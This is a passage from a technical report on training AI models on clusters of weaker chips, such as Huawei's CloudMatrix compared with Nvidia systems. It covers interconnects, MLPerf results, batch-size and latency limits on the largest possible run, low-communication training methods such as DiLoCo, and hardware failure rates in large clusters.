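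The CloudMatrix lags Nvidia's NVL72 less in link speed than in computing speed. A Blackwell chip computes 3.2 times as fast as a 910C, but its link is only 2.3 times as fast as the 910C's, which runs at 0.4 terabytes per second in the CloudMatrix. The CloudMatrix therefore has about 40 per cent more bandwidth for each unit of computing speed. Other estimates of its link speed are lower. Liao's total for the whole system works out at 0.35 terabytes per second per chip. Blablová and Rahman's figure for the 910C works out at 0.27 if it counts both directions, which would make the ratio of bandwidth to computing speed about the same as Nvidia's.

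The harder case for Cluster B, in which all its links are a third as fast as A's, illustrates what such a domain can do for training. With eight chips per layer, the gradient exchange took 2.93 times as long as the backward calculation, and a step took 7.2 units against A's 3.7. Each copy of the model has 16 pipeline stages and takes up 128 chips.

Now suppose that B's owner groups the chips into domains of 384, each of which holds exactly three copies of the model:

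1. The three copies average their gradients with one another over the fast links. Each chip ends up with a third of the gradients it held before, already combined.
2. Each chip exchanges only this third over the scale-out network.
3. The three copies share the finished averages over the fast links.

Traffic on the scale-out network falls to a third, so the exchange takes 98 per cent as long as the backward calculation and can run alongside it without lengthening the step. The averaging inside the domain occupies the fast links for about another 22 per cent, when they would otherwise be idle. Activation exchanges take 36 per cent as long as the forward calculation, as they do on A. A step on B therefore takes about 3.7 units, which matches A, although B's chips and links are all three times slower.

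This works because each domain of 384 weak chips is equivalent, for the outside network, to one replica of 128 strong ones. The domain sends the same amount of data through three times as many network cards, each a third as fast. A's owner would gain little from larger domains here, since A already hides its gradient exchange. The calculation is as idealised as the earlier one, but it supports Liao's claim that engineers can lower the penalty for weak chips. It also shows that they need a non-blocking network several times larger than Nvidia's to do so.

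### Copper and optical links

A network of that size adds expense that doesn't appear in the chips' specifications. Copper cables can carry signals directly inside a rack, but at these speeds copper only works over a few metres, so links between racks usually have to be optical. An optical link needs a transceiver, a small device that turns electrical signals into light and back, at each end. Every transceiver uses power and can fail.

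Nvidia puts its 72 chips in one rack largely so that it can connect them with copper. The CloudMatrix has 6,912 400-gigabit-per-second transceivers, or 18 per chip. Patel and colleagues attribute 14 of the 18 to the scale-up network, which would be consistent with seven links per chip and a transceiver at each end of a link. They describe the system as entirely optical, but Epoch AI writes that Huawei uses copper inside each rack. A quarter of the CloudMatrix's racks hold switches and no accelerators, as would a fifth of the Atlas 950's cabinets.

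Nvidia considered the same trade in 2022, when it announced a system that would have joined 256 H100s with optical links and two tiers of switches. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia never put it into production because it was too expensive, used too much power and was unreliable. So a company with access to the best chips decided that a large optical domain wasn't worth these drawbacks. It may decide differently for later generations, since it plans to join 576 chips with copper links inside the racks and optical links between them. Epoch AI expects that system in 2028.

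Huawei's larger domain also uses more electricity. Patel and colleagues estimate that the CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times the power of an NVL72 and uses 2.5 times as much per FLOP, slightly more than Liao's figures imply. It uses 1.9 times as much per unit of memory bandwidth and 1.2 times as much per unit of memory capacity. Patel and colleagues, like Huang, do not regard electricity as a limit in China.

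### Measured training speed

Training tests show how much performance developers get from a given peak speed and link speed. Patel and Nishball report Nvidia's tests on clusters of H100s. For Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, model FLOP utilisation (MFU) stayed around 54 per cent in BF16 and 43 per cent in FP8 as the cluster grew from 576 to 2,304 chips. For the 70-billion-parameter version, going from 64 to 2,048 chips lowered MFU from 54.5 to 53.7 per cent in BF16 and from 38.1 to 35.5 per cent in FP8. The drop was larger in FP8, probably because faster arithmetic leaves less time to move data between chips without delaying the computation.

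These tests measure weak scaling, in which the batch grows with the cluster so each chip's workload stays the same. When Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 16,000 H100s, it achieved an MFU of 41 per cent in BF16, and 38 per cent in a later phase with longer texts. The lower MFU in the real run cannot be attributed to cluster size alone, because software improved over the same period. On 128 H100s, Nvidia's engineers raised the MFU of the 175-billion-parameter model from 34 to 54 per cent during 2024 without changing the hardware. That gain of about 60 per cent is as large as many differences between systems that people attribute to chips or networks.

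The GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much per chip as the H100 to buy and operate, and draws 1,200 watts instead of 700. Its peak arithmetic speed is 2.5 times as high, so it matches the H100's training compute per dollar if its MFU is about two thirds of the H100's. According to DataCrunch, Nvidia has advertised a training speed up to four times that of the H100 for a very large mixture-of-experts model. This figure is an advertised maximum, not an independent measurement. If both chips use the same number format, faster arithmetic explains a factor of 2.5, and the larger domain, faster memory and better software would have to supply the remaining factor of 1.6.

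MLPerf Training, a series of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, provides firmer comparisons. Companies measure how long their systems take to train a given model to a set quality. The latest round, version 6.1, appeared on 16 November 2026 and includes DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. The table combines training times in minutes from Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, NVIDIA (2026), Google and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*.

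| Chips | Nvidia Rubin | Nvidia GB300 | Google Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16.12 | 31.96 | – |
| 1,024 | 4.14 | 8.03 | – |
| 2,048 | – | – | 5.03 |
| 4,096 | – | – | 2.62 |
| 8,192 | – | 1.53 | 1.70 |
| 10,240 | – | 1.38 | – |

A Rubin chip trains this model about twice as fast as a GB300, the later version of Blackwell. On the other six benchmarks of the round, NVIDIA reports gains of 1.4 to 1.6 times. Rubin's FP8 peak is about 3.3 times the GB300's. If both chips did most of the work in FP8, a developer would need twice as many GB300s to match Rubin's speed, but only about 60 per cent of the nominal FLOP/s, because the GB300s would be using a larger share of their peak. That may change as the software for Rubin matures. NVIDIA's engineers made the GB300 1.3 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3 in three months, reaching a reported 1,648 teraFLOP/s per chip, about a third of its FP8 peak.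 One of their changes made nearly all of the expert traffic run at the same time as calculation, which raised speed by 8 per cent.

Memory capacity also affects how much chips have to communicate. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, trained the model on 256 Rubin chips in 17.65 minutes, 2.7 times as fast as on 256 of its GB200s, which must therefore have taken about 48 minutes. Google Cloud's 256 GB300s took 32 minutes, although they have the same FP8 peak as the GB200s and equally fast links inside the rack. Different companies tuned the two systems, which may explain part of the gap. NVIDIA attributes the GB300's advantage to a larger power budget and to more memory, which lets developers spread a model over fewer chips.

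Adding chips at first speeds up training almost proportionally, but the gains then shrink. Four times as many Rubin chips made training 3.9 times as fast, an efficiency of 97 per cent. Eight times as many GB300s (8,192 instead of 1,024) made training only 5.2 times as fast, an efficiency of 66 per cent. Dense models lose efficiency too. In a round a year earlier, NVIDIA reported 85 per cent efficiency for Llama 3.1 405B when going from 512 to 5,120 Blackwell chips.

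We can use these times to put an upper limit on how much longer training would take on weaker chips. A chip that is half as fast in everything, including its memory and links, can run the same program in twice the time. So 4,096 half-speed TPUs would take at most 5.24 minutes to match what 2,048 real ones did in 5.03, or up to 4 per cent longer. But 8,192 half-speed TPUs would take up to 3.40 minutes to match what 4,096 real ones did in 2.62, or up to 30 per cent longer. And 8,192 chips with an eighth of a GB300's speed would take up to 12.2 minutes to match what 1,024 GB300s did in 8.03, or up to about 50 per cent longer.

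The loss thus depends heavily on how much work the developer was already giving each chip. Benchmarks give each chip very little, since they finish in minutes and would need more data if the batch were too large. A frontier run can give each chip more, within limits on batch size.

All 8,192 Ironwood chips in these results fit in a single pod, while the same number of GB300s fill more than a hundred racks, each its own domain. Yet the two systems scaled about equally well, keeping about 86 or 87 per cent of their efficiency with each doubling in chip count. Ironwood took 11 per cent longer at 8,192 chips, mostly because its peak performance is slightly lower. The systems differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of domain size, and Hardwareluxx warns against reading such results as comparisons of chips alone. Still, the results suggest that developers with strong chips and a good scale-out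 network don't need thousands of chips in one domain.

Huawei's systems have no comparable results. Hardwareluxx lists the largest entries for each accelerator in the round, and all of them use chips from Nvidia, Google or AMD. The case for using the CloudMatrix for training therefore rests on specifications and calculations, and Epoch AI considers the evidence from production work too limited to conclude that system design makes up for the weaker chips.

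### Early trouble with dense racks

Dense racks also caused problems. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody, including the most experienced operators, had yet been able to complete a large training run on the GB200 NVL72. The copper backplane that connects its 72 chips remained unreliable after long testing, and operators lacked good tools for finding the faults. Developers still trained frontier models on H100s, H200s and TPUs, so for a time Nvidia's less dense hardware was more useful.

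Operators have since joined many of these racks. Nvidia and Microsoft each ran the latest DeepSeek-V3 benchmark on 10,240 chips, Nvidia with GB300s and Microsoft with GB200s. Nvidia's entry used 64 of the 72 chips in each of 160 racks. Models divide more evenly into 64 parts, and the other eight chips can serve as spares, but this leaves only eight ninths of each rack's peak performance in use. Hardwareluxx also reports that SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre contains 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. A benchmark that lasts 83 seconds is little evidence of reliability over weeks, but purchases on that scale suggest that operators have brought the early faults under control.

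Huawei has a harder version of the same problem. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia struggled to manufacture racks with 72 chips, while an Atlas 950 has more than a hundred times as many, plus switches and optical modules that can also fail.

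## How large a synchronised training run can grow

Fast links let more chips share a training step, but steps must still run in sequence, and the chips have only one batch of text to divide in each step. As a cluster grows, either each chip's share becomes too small or the batch exceeds the critical batch size. A cluster of weaker chips reaches these limits at a lower total speed, because it needs more chips to achieve the same speed.

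### The critical batch size

A gradient calculated from a little text is a noisy guide to how the parameters should change, and a larger batch averages out some of the noise. While the noise dominates, doubling the batch halves the number of steps, and the model needs no more text in total. Once the gradient is fairly accurate, more text per step adds little. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with a formula from earlier work:

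tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + B ÷ B₀)

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + B₀ ÷ B)

B is the batch size and B₀ the critical batch size, both in tokens. A run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of training tokens. Quadrupling both the batch size and the number of chips from there keeps the time per step the same and cuts the number of steps from 2 to 1.25 times the minimum, so the run is only 1.6 times as fast.

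Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras fitted their laws to hundreds of small models. They found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training text and does not depend on model size. In one test, a model with 610 million parameters reached its lowest loss, 2.563, with batches of 252 text sequences. With the same amount of text, the loss was 2.592 at four times that batch size and 2.891 at 32 times.

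Zhang and colleagues fitted a law in 2024 that puts the critical batch size at 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47. Their definition of critical batch size is stricter than the one in the formula above, because it allows a run only 20 per cent more training tokens than the minimum, rather than twice the minimum.

| Training tokens | Critical batch size by Zhang's law |
|---|---|
| 10.4 billion | 1.2 million tokens |
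| 152 billion | 4.1 million tokens |
| 15 trillion | 36 million tokens |
| 250 trillion | 134 million tokens |

Experiments support the first row. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs of 10.4 billion tokens in which batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens reached losses within 0.004 of each other, so the law is, if anything, slightly cautious at that scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) relies on the law for runs of up to 152 billion tokens, with a 20 per cent safety margin. The last two rows are extrapolations. The best batch size also changes during a run, because as a model gets better, it takes more text to estimate how to improve it further. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) therefore measures a local critical batch size throughout a single run.

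Because of this exponent, the critical batch grows much more slowly than the arithmetic a run needs, so a developer who adds chips in proportion to the arithmetic eventually has too little work for each one. Training a model 100 times as large on 100 times as much text takes 10,000 times the arithmetic, but the critical batch grows only about ninefold.

Cluster B, the hypothetical cluster of 300,000 chips a third as fast as Cluster A's, took 4.7 units of time for its best step with links a third as fast and batches of 16 million tokens, against 3.7 for Cluster A. Doubling the batch to 32 million tokens would halve the part of that time spent on gradients and cut the total to 4.3 units for the same amount of text. But if both laws hold, a run of 15 trillion tokens would need about 8 per cent more text with the larger batch, which cancels the gain.

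### From batch size to a maximum run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use these limits to calculate the largest run that a developer can finish in three months. They assume a dense model that consists only of matrix multiplications and is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the influential 2022 Chinchilla study found to make the best use of computing power. They set the batch size at 4 million tokens and the number of layers at 100. Both numbers should grow with the model, but at about the same pace, and only their ratio affects the result. They also assume that hardware never fails and that chips move data while they calculate.

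The calculation treats an eight-chip server as one large chip that computes at P FLOP/s, receives W bytes per second from the network and has a memory bandwidth of V bytes per second. In 16-bit arithmetic it goes as follows:

1. **Find the smallest efficient piece of work.** To stay busy, a server needs a square block of parameters with sides of at least w = 4P ÷ 3W, and microbatches of at least s = 2P ÷ V tokens. For eight H100s these are the figures of 26,400 and 591 mentioned earlier.
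2. **Count the pieces.** Each of the L layers becomes a pipeline stage, and the batch must supply each replica with about 2L microbatches to avoid idle time. A model with M parameters can then occupy M × B ÷ (4Lw²s) servers.
3. **Calculate the work.** Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter and token, so 20M tokens require 120M² FLOP.
4. **Match the two.** If the servers run at full speed for T seconds, the largest model they can finish has M = B × P × T ÷ (480Lw²s) parameters.

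For H100s this gives a model of about 13 trillion parameters and a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP on about 2.5 million chips. The cluster would have 34 replicas of 100 stages each, with 91 servers sharing each layer. In the researchers' fuller simulation, the threshold is also 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They define the threshold as the point where utilisation drops below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain.

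Beyond the threshold, adding chips still speeds up training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall in inverse proportion to roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the chips would still make training about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast. Additional chips stop helping, as ChinaTalk predicts they eventually will, only at a second limit, which is set by latency.

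Latency is the delay before a calculation or message gets under way, however small it is. A training step passes through four matrix multiplications per layer, one after another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each, about half of it for starting the calculation on the chip and half for the network. With 100 layers, no step can take less than 3.6 milliseconds, and since a run has 20M ÷ B steps,

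M ≤ T × B ÷ (80 × L × latency)

A three-month training run has time for at most about 2.2 billion steps, which limits it to a model of about 440 trillion parameters and about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP of compute. Adding chips cannot raise this limit, because the remaining time is not spent on work that they could share. Latency starts to cause losses in smaller runs, at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

### How close the frontier is

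Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a late-2024 summary of the same work, put the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the growth of training compute at four to five times a year. Leading developers disclose little about their newest models, so a current figure has to be extrapolated from this trend. Two more years of growth at that rate would bring the largest run to about 10²⁷ FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold for H100s.

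Installed hardware also suggests that the threshold is about this far away. If all 550,000 Blackwell chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2 worked on a single run for three months, they would do about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, assuming the same utilisation (0.4) and effective training time (0.9) as for clusters A and B. If frontier runs kept growing at the historical rate, they would reach the threshold around 2028.

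But the threshold is uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The batch size matters most, because the largest possible run grows with its square. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's batch size of 4 million tokens looks low today. A model at their threshold would train on about 250 trillion tokens, for which Zhang's law allows batches of 134 million. When Epoch AI put a version of that law into the full simulation, the point at which utilisation drops moved from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. An even steeper law from the Chinese developer DeepSeek moved it to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

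Faster networks also raise the threshold. In the simulation, connecting any number of H100s at the speed of links within a server raised it twentyfold, to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Current racks provide part of this benefit by connecting 72 chips with fast links.

Other assumptions make the limit look more distant than it is. The simulation searches for the best combination of stages and chips per layer, but developers normally keep the chips that share a layer inside one server or rack, and few would spread a layer over 91 servers. Cluster A in the earlier example had 16 stages and eight chips per layer, which is why it could barely hide its gradient exchange even with only 100,000 chips.

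### The same limits for weaker chips

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph analyse Nvidia's chips, but their formulas also apply to slower ones. Replacing w and s with the hardware figures that determine them shows that the size of the largest efficient model grows with W²V ÷ P², and the run's compute grows with the square of that size. The table applies this to servers whose chips are a third as fast as H100s.

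| Hardware | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Servers of eight H100s | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Speed, links and memory bandwidth all a third, eight chips per server | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| The same chips, 24 per server | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Speed a third, links and memory bandwidth unchanged, eight chips per server | 1.6 × 10³⁰ |

In the second row, chips and links are slower by the same factor, so the smallest efficient piece of work stays the same size. A given model can therefore keep as many weak chips busy as strong ones, but the weak chips train it at a third of the speed. The largest model they can finish in three months is a third of the size, and its training run uses a ninth of the compute, because compute grows with the square of the model's size.

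This puts the bandwidth limit for such chips at only about twice the extrapolated size of today's frontier runs. A developer with strong chips would be equally close to its limit after another year and a half of growth. Grouping three times as many weak chips into each fast domain removes the difference, assuming the links inside the larger domain don't become a bottleneck. This agrees with the calculation for domains of 384 chips in the previous section.

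The last row is less realistic, but it explains why, in the original analysis, servers of A100s have a higher threshold (3 × 10²⁸ FLOP) than servers of H100s, even though A100s are slower. A100s have more network and memory bandwidth for each unit of computing speed. The higher limit helps only a developer who can buy, connect and power several times as many chips.

The latency limit does not depend directly on chip speed, but slower chips can lower it a little because more of them are needed. In a separate analysis of whether scaling can continue until 2030, Epoch AI estimates that with Nvidia's standard communication software, each doubling of the number of servers in an exchange adds 10 microseconds to the delay. In its example, 2,000 chips share a layer and each multiplication takes at least 50 microseconds. With 6,000 chips, the delay would be about 59 microseconds, which would make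 the largest possible run about a quarter smaller. That loss is minor compared with the ninefold difference in the bandwidth limit. Even the lower of Epoch AI's estimates for the latency limit, 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, is thousands of times the extrapolated size of today's runs.

### Whether late gradients can ruin a model

All these limits affect the speed of training. In synchronous training, the chips wait for one another, so late gradients can't stop a model from learning, despite ChinaTalk's stronger claim that they can.

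If a message takes too long, the software stops waiting. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that treats a replica as failed after 60 seconds without a response and continues with the others. The next update averages fewer gradients, but all of them come from the same version of the model. A replica that rejoins copies the current parameters and contributes zeros until it has caught up. In trials with 256 GPUs, such interruptions caused some variation during training but had no significant effect on the finished model.

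Asynchronous training can do real harm. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, trained a model of 2 billion parameters on eight groups of Google TPUs from two generations. The slowest group was naturally 18 per cent behind the fastest, and the engineers added further random delays. They then compared three rules for merging the groups' work:

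| Rule | Time spent on useful work | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Merge as soon as one is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Merge after a short extra wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

When updates were merged without any wait, the model lost nearly a third of its vision score. ChinaTalk refers to this kind of damage, though the model kept learning even in this case. Adding a wait of at most one training step repaired the damage, and the chips were not left idle because they kept calculating during the wait. A developer with a slow network can therefore lose time by waiting or quality by not waiting long enough, but a slow network alone does not force a loss of quality.

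### Synchronous training across buildings

A synchronous run can span several buildings. Meta's network joins about 100,000 GPUs in several neighbouring buildings. Compared with two GPUs in the same rack, latency is 7 times as high between racks, 15 times between sections of a building and 30 times between buildings. The connections between sections and buildings are also oversubscribed by a factor of 2.8, so they can carry only about 36% of the data that the GPUs could send at once.

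Salpekar and colleagues therefore use just 10 to 20 replicas of several thousand GPUs each, and keep each replica within a section or building so that only gradients travel between buildings. By the formula for gradient traffic, a replica of H100s with 50-gigabyte-per-second network cards needs about 20,000 tokens per step to hide the exchange at full bandwidth, and about 56,000 at 1/2.8 of that bandwidth. If 20 replicas share a batch of 16 million tokens, each has 800,000, far more than it needs. The higher latency hardly matters either, since a step takes about 20 seconds.

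Large replicas reduce the traffic between buildings, but when the chips are weak, thousands of them must share the work of a single copy of the model, which adds traffic inside the building.

Data centres far apart could still share a very large training run. Epoch AI considers data centres across the United States connected by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Communication would take 110 milliseconds per update, allowing 240 million updates in 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, that would be enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

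Bandwidth is a tighter constraint over such distances. One current 51.2-terabit-per-second switch per site would take about five seconds to exchange the gradients of a 16-trillion-parameter model, and would limit a 300-day run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expects developers to install many switches in parallel, which could allow runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2030. A developer who needs more chips than one site can hold could therefore spread them over several sites by paying for the extra fibre and switches.

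### Averaging less often

Developers can also reduce the traffic by letting groups of chips train separately for a while. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024. It works as follows:

1. Each group, called a learner, starts from the same parameters and trains on its own text for H steps, often between 30 and several hundred.
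2. It calculates how far its parameters have moved from the starting point.
3. The learners average these differences.
4. A second optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared model. It carries some momentum over from earlier rounds, which works much better than simply averaging the parameters.

Learners exchange data once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. A later version sends the model in fragments at different times, which also lowers peak traffic. It also lets the learners keep training while the fragments are in transit.

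*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares ordinary data-parallel training with DiLoCo, which exchanges data less often, for a small language model on two machines. Ordinary training moved about 200,000 gigabytes and reached a perplexity of 34.13 (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better). DiLoCo moved 94 gigabytes and reached 35.35 when exchanging every 128 steps, and moved 24 gigabytes and reached 36.37 when exchanging every 512 steps. On four machines, however, DiLoCo exchanging every 128 steps did slightly better than ordinary training, so differences of this size may partly be due to chance.

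Other tests found a similar gap. In *AutoLoCo* (2026), ordinary training reached a loss of 2.723 and DiLoCo 2.802. A variant that adapts the intervals between exchanges reached 2.784 with 27 per cent fewer exchanges. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the avoidable part of the loss is inversely proportional to the sixth root of training compute. If that is right, and about 1.0 of the 2.723 is avoidable, DiLoCo would need roughly 1.6 times as much compute to close the gap of 0.08.

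Better variants of DiLoCo nearly match the loss of ordinary training, at least in small models. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) tests SparseLoCo, which sends only a small part of each update. On a mixture-of-experts model with 645 million parameters, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.741, compared with 2.739 for ordinary training and 2.803 for DiLoCo.

Douillard and colleagues report the strongest results at a larger scale. They trained a model of 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens with eight learners, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training. The model scored 69.8 on text and 58.8 on vision, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. They also matched ordinary training with a model of 9 billion parameters, though on only 141 billion tokens.

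Larger runs are harder to judge. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a version for models of more than 100 billion parameters and claims a 357-fold speedup with negligible loss of quality. That speedup is plausible only relative to ordinary training over the same slow links, not relative to training on a cluster with fast links. Large runs also tend to lack a control, because few can afford to repeat one with ordinary training, as *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* acknowledges. The evidence that DiLoCo-type methods perform nearly as well as ordinary training is therefore good up to about 10 billion parameters but limited at the size of frontier models.

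For a cluster of weak chips, the number of learners matters even more than the size of the model. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) finds that all the low-communication methods it tests fall further behind ordinary training as the number of learners rises from 1 to 128. Its own method, IsoLoCo, reached a loss 0.027 lower than DiLoCo's with one learner and 0.195 lower with 128, mostly because DiLoCo performs so poorly with that many.

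Cluster B, with eight chips per layer, has more than 2,300 replicas. If its owner grouped them into eight learners, each learner would still contain almost 300 replicas that have to average their gradients at every step. Making every replica its own learner would remove that traffic, but no published test has used close to that many learners. DiLoCo is therefore useful for joining several well-connected clusters but poorly suited to overcoming slow links within one.

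Douillard and colleagues' system does make it easier to combine strong and weak hardware. In an ordinary synchronous run, old chips delay the new ones. In their system, each learner works at its own pace, and contributions from learners that have processed more text count for more. The researchers also tested adding chips partway through a run. When four times as many chips were available for half of the work, training time fell by 38 per cent with their system and 20 per cent with ordinary training. With only 25 or 50 per cent more chips, ordinary training became slower, because bringing them in took time and gradient exchanges took longer.

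### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among separate groups of chips than pretraining is. The model generates many answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and a training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers requires no gradients, so each group of chips that holds a copy of the model can work alone, communicating with the rest of the cluster only to fetch new parameters and send back its answers.

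A model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3, occupies 405 gigabytes in 8-bit numbers, which fits in the memory of one server with eight Ascend 910Cs. A server with a single 50-gigabyte-per-second network card could load a new version in about eight seconds. A batch of 16 million tokens, with 8 bytes for each token and its probability, is only 128 megabytes. A developer can put such servers in another building or city and add thousands of them without the servers slowing one another down.

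Training still needs a tightly connected cluster, and answers have to be generated about as fast as that cluster uses them. If the cluster waits for every answer, the longest ones delay it, but if it doesn't wait, it trains on answers generated by an older version of the model, which raises the same problem as a stale gradient. Developers can limit the age of the answers or correct for it, so, as with DiLoCo, they have some room to trade quality for less waiting.

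Chip strength matters here in a way that adding chips cannot make up for. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the server must read all the parameters in use. At 3.2 terabytes per second per chip, eight 910Cs need at least 16 milliseconds per token for the 405-billion-parameter model, so a 30,000-token answer takes about 8 minutes. Eight B200s, at 8 terabytes per second each, need about 3 minutes. Eight of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, which Epoch AI lists at 4 terabytes per second with release planned for the fourth quarter of 2026, would need about 6 minutes.

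Each round of reinforcement learning with long answers takes longer on chips with slow memory. Adding servers doesn't solve this, because it increases the number of answers generated at once without making any single answer finish sooner. A developer can shorten the wait by spreading the model over more chips with fast links, or by using a mixture-of-experts model, which reads only part of its parameters for each token.

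## How often large clusters fail

The comparison of clusters A and B has so far assumed that hardware never fails. In a synchronous run, a single fault usually interrupts the whole job, and a cluster of weaker chips has more parts that can fail.

### From one chip to many

Suppose a chip fails at a constant rate of r failures per hour. In a very short interval dt, it fails with probability r × dt and survives with probability 1 − r × dt. To survive a longer time t, it has to survive t ÷ dt such intervals in a row, and the product of these probabilities approaches exp(−r × t) as the intervals get shorter. If N chips fail independently of one another, the probability that all of them survive is the product of N such terms:

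probability of no failure = exp(−N × r × t)

The mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average wait until the first failure. Integrating the survival probability over all times t gives

MTTF = 1 ÷ (N × r)

The chips need not be equally reliable. Independent failure rates add up, so r can stand for their average.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FFTrainer*, work through an example with GPUs that each fail once in 80,000 hours, or about nine years. A cluster of 16,384 has a 46 per cent chance of a failure within three hours, and a cluster of 65,536 has a 91 per cent chance. By the formula, their MTTFs are 4.9 and 1.2 hours. (Elsewhere Zhao and colleagues give three hours for 16,000 GPUs, which does not follow from the same rate.)

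At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, Cluster A, with 100,000 chips, has an MTTF of 30 minutes, and about one hour in seven passes without a failure. Cluster B has 300,000 chips. If they are as reliable as Cluster A's, its MTTF is 10 minutes, and about one hour in 400 passes without a failure.

### Measured rates

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyses eleven months of data from two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100s in total. Among jobs on more than 128 GPUs, it counts those that ended because a server failed and those that failed at about the same time as a health check reported a serious hardware problem. The larger cluster, RSC-1, had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days (one server running for one day), and RSC-2 had 2.34.

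The MTTF of real jobs fell in inverse proportion to the number of GPUs, as the formula predicts, at least from 32 to about 4,000 GPUs. Kokolis and colleagues use RSC-1's failure rate to project an MTTF of 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes for jobs on 131,072. They also give 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, but this is inconsistent with their other figures, because a rate of 6.50 implies 29 hours at that size and the same paper gives around 10 hours for jobs four times as large.

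According to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed most of them to hardware. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) converts this to one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, although it counts all 419 as hardware failures. Lablup, which makes software for running GPU clusters, also recorded 17 failures in 55 days on its own cluster of 504 B200s in eight-GPU servers. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 8 per 1,000 server-days.

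Salpekar and colleagues describe a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. The table converts all these rates to the same units, assuming eight GPUs per server.

| Cluster or job | Failures per 1,000 server-days | Chip-hours per failure | MTTF at 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC-1 (A100) | 6.50 | 29,500 | 18 minutes |
| RSC-2 (A100) | 2.34 | 82,000 | 49 minutes |
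| Llama 3 405B (H100) | 3.8 | 50,700 | 30 minutes |
| Lablup's cluster (B200) | 4.9 | 39,100 | 23 minutes |
| Meta's later job | 2.3 | 83,500 | 50 minutes |

Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions of the later job by cause. High-bandwidth memory caused 155 of them, or 23 per cent. Devices on PCIe, which connects a server's processors to its other components, caused 18 per cent. Timeouts in the communication software accounted for 9 per cent, and faulty GPU arithmetic and software bugs for 7 per cent each. Faulty arithmetic used to be the most common cause, until Meta fixed particular faults and began to remove malfunctioning GPUs aggressively.

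Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78 per cent of the interruptions to hardware. The clearly hardware-related categories add up to only about 65 per cent, so the 78 per cent figure must include some of the timeouts, reboots or maintenance.

### Fifty minutes or eighteen

At this later job's failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues plan for a failure every 18 minutes at that size. They do not explain the difference, and they describe the 18-minute figure as an estimate in their introduction but as production data later.

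The figure may well come from RSC-1. Salpekar and colleagues' largest test used 98,304 H100s, and RSC-1's failure rate of 6.50 gives an MTTF of 18.0 minutes for that many GPUs. They are very unlikely to have measured the rate in the test itself, since they ran it only once, briefly, and shut down a replica on purpose.

Servers in a larger cluster may actually fail more often, for example because the network spans several buildings. However, the failure rate per server would have to be 2.8 times as high. Switches and cables caused only 5 per cent of the interruptions on 32,000 GPUs, so the connections between buildings would have to be far less reliable to explain such an increase.

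Neither explanation is certain, so both figures are worth keeping. Operators of a 100,000-GPU cluster could expect an MTTF of 50 minutes after weeding out many bad parts, and 18 minutes is a reasonable assumption for a newer or less well-maintained cluster. For Cluster B, the corresponding figures are 17 and 6 minutes.

### Failures with a common cause

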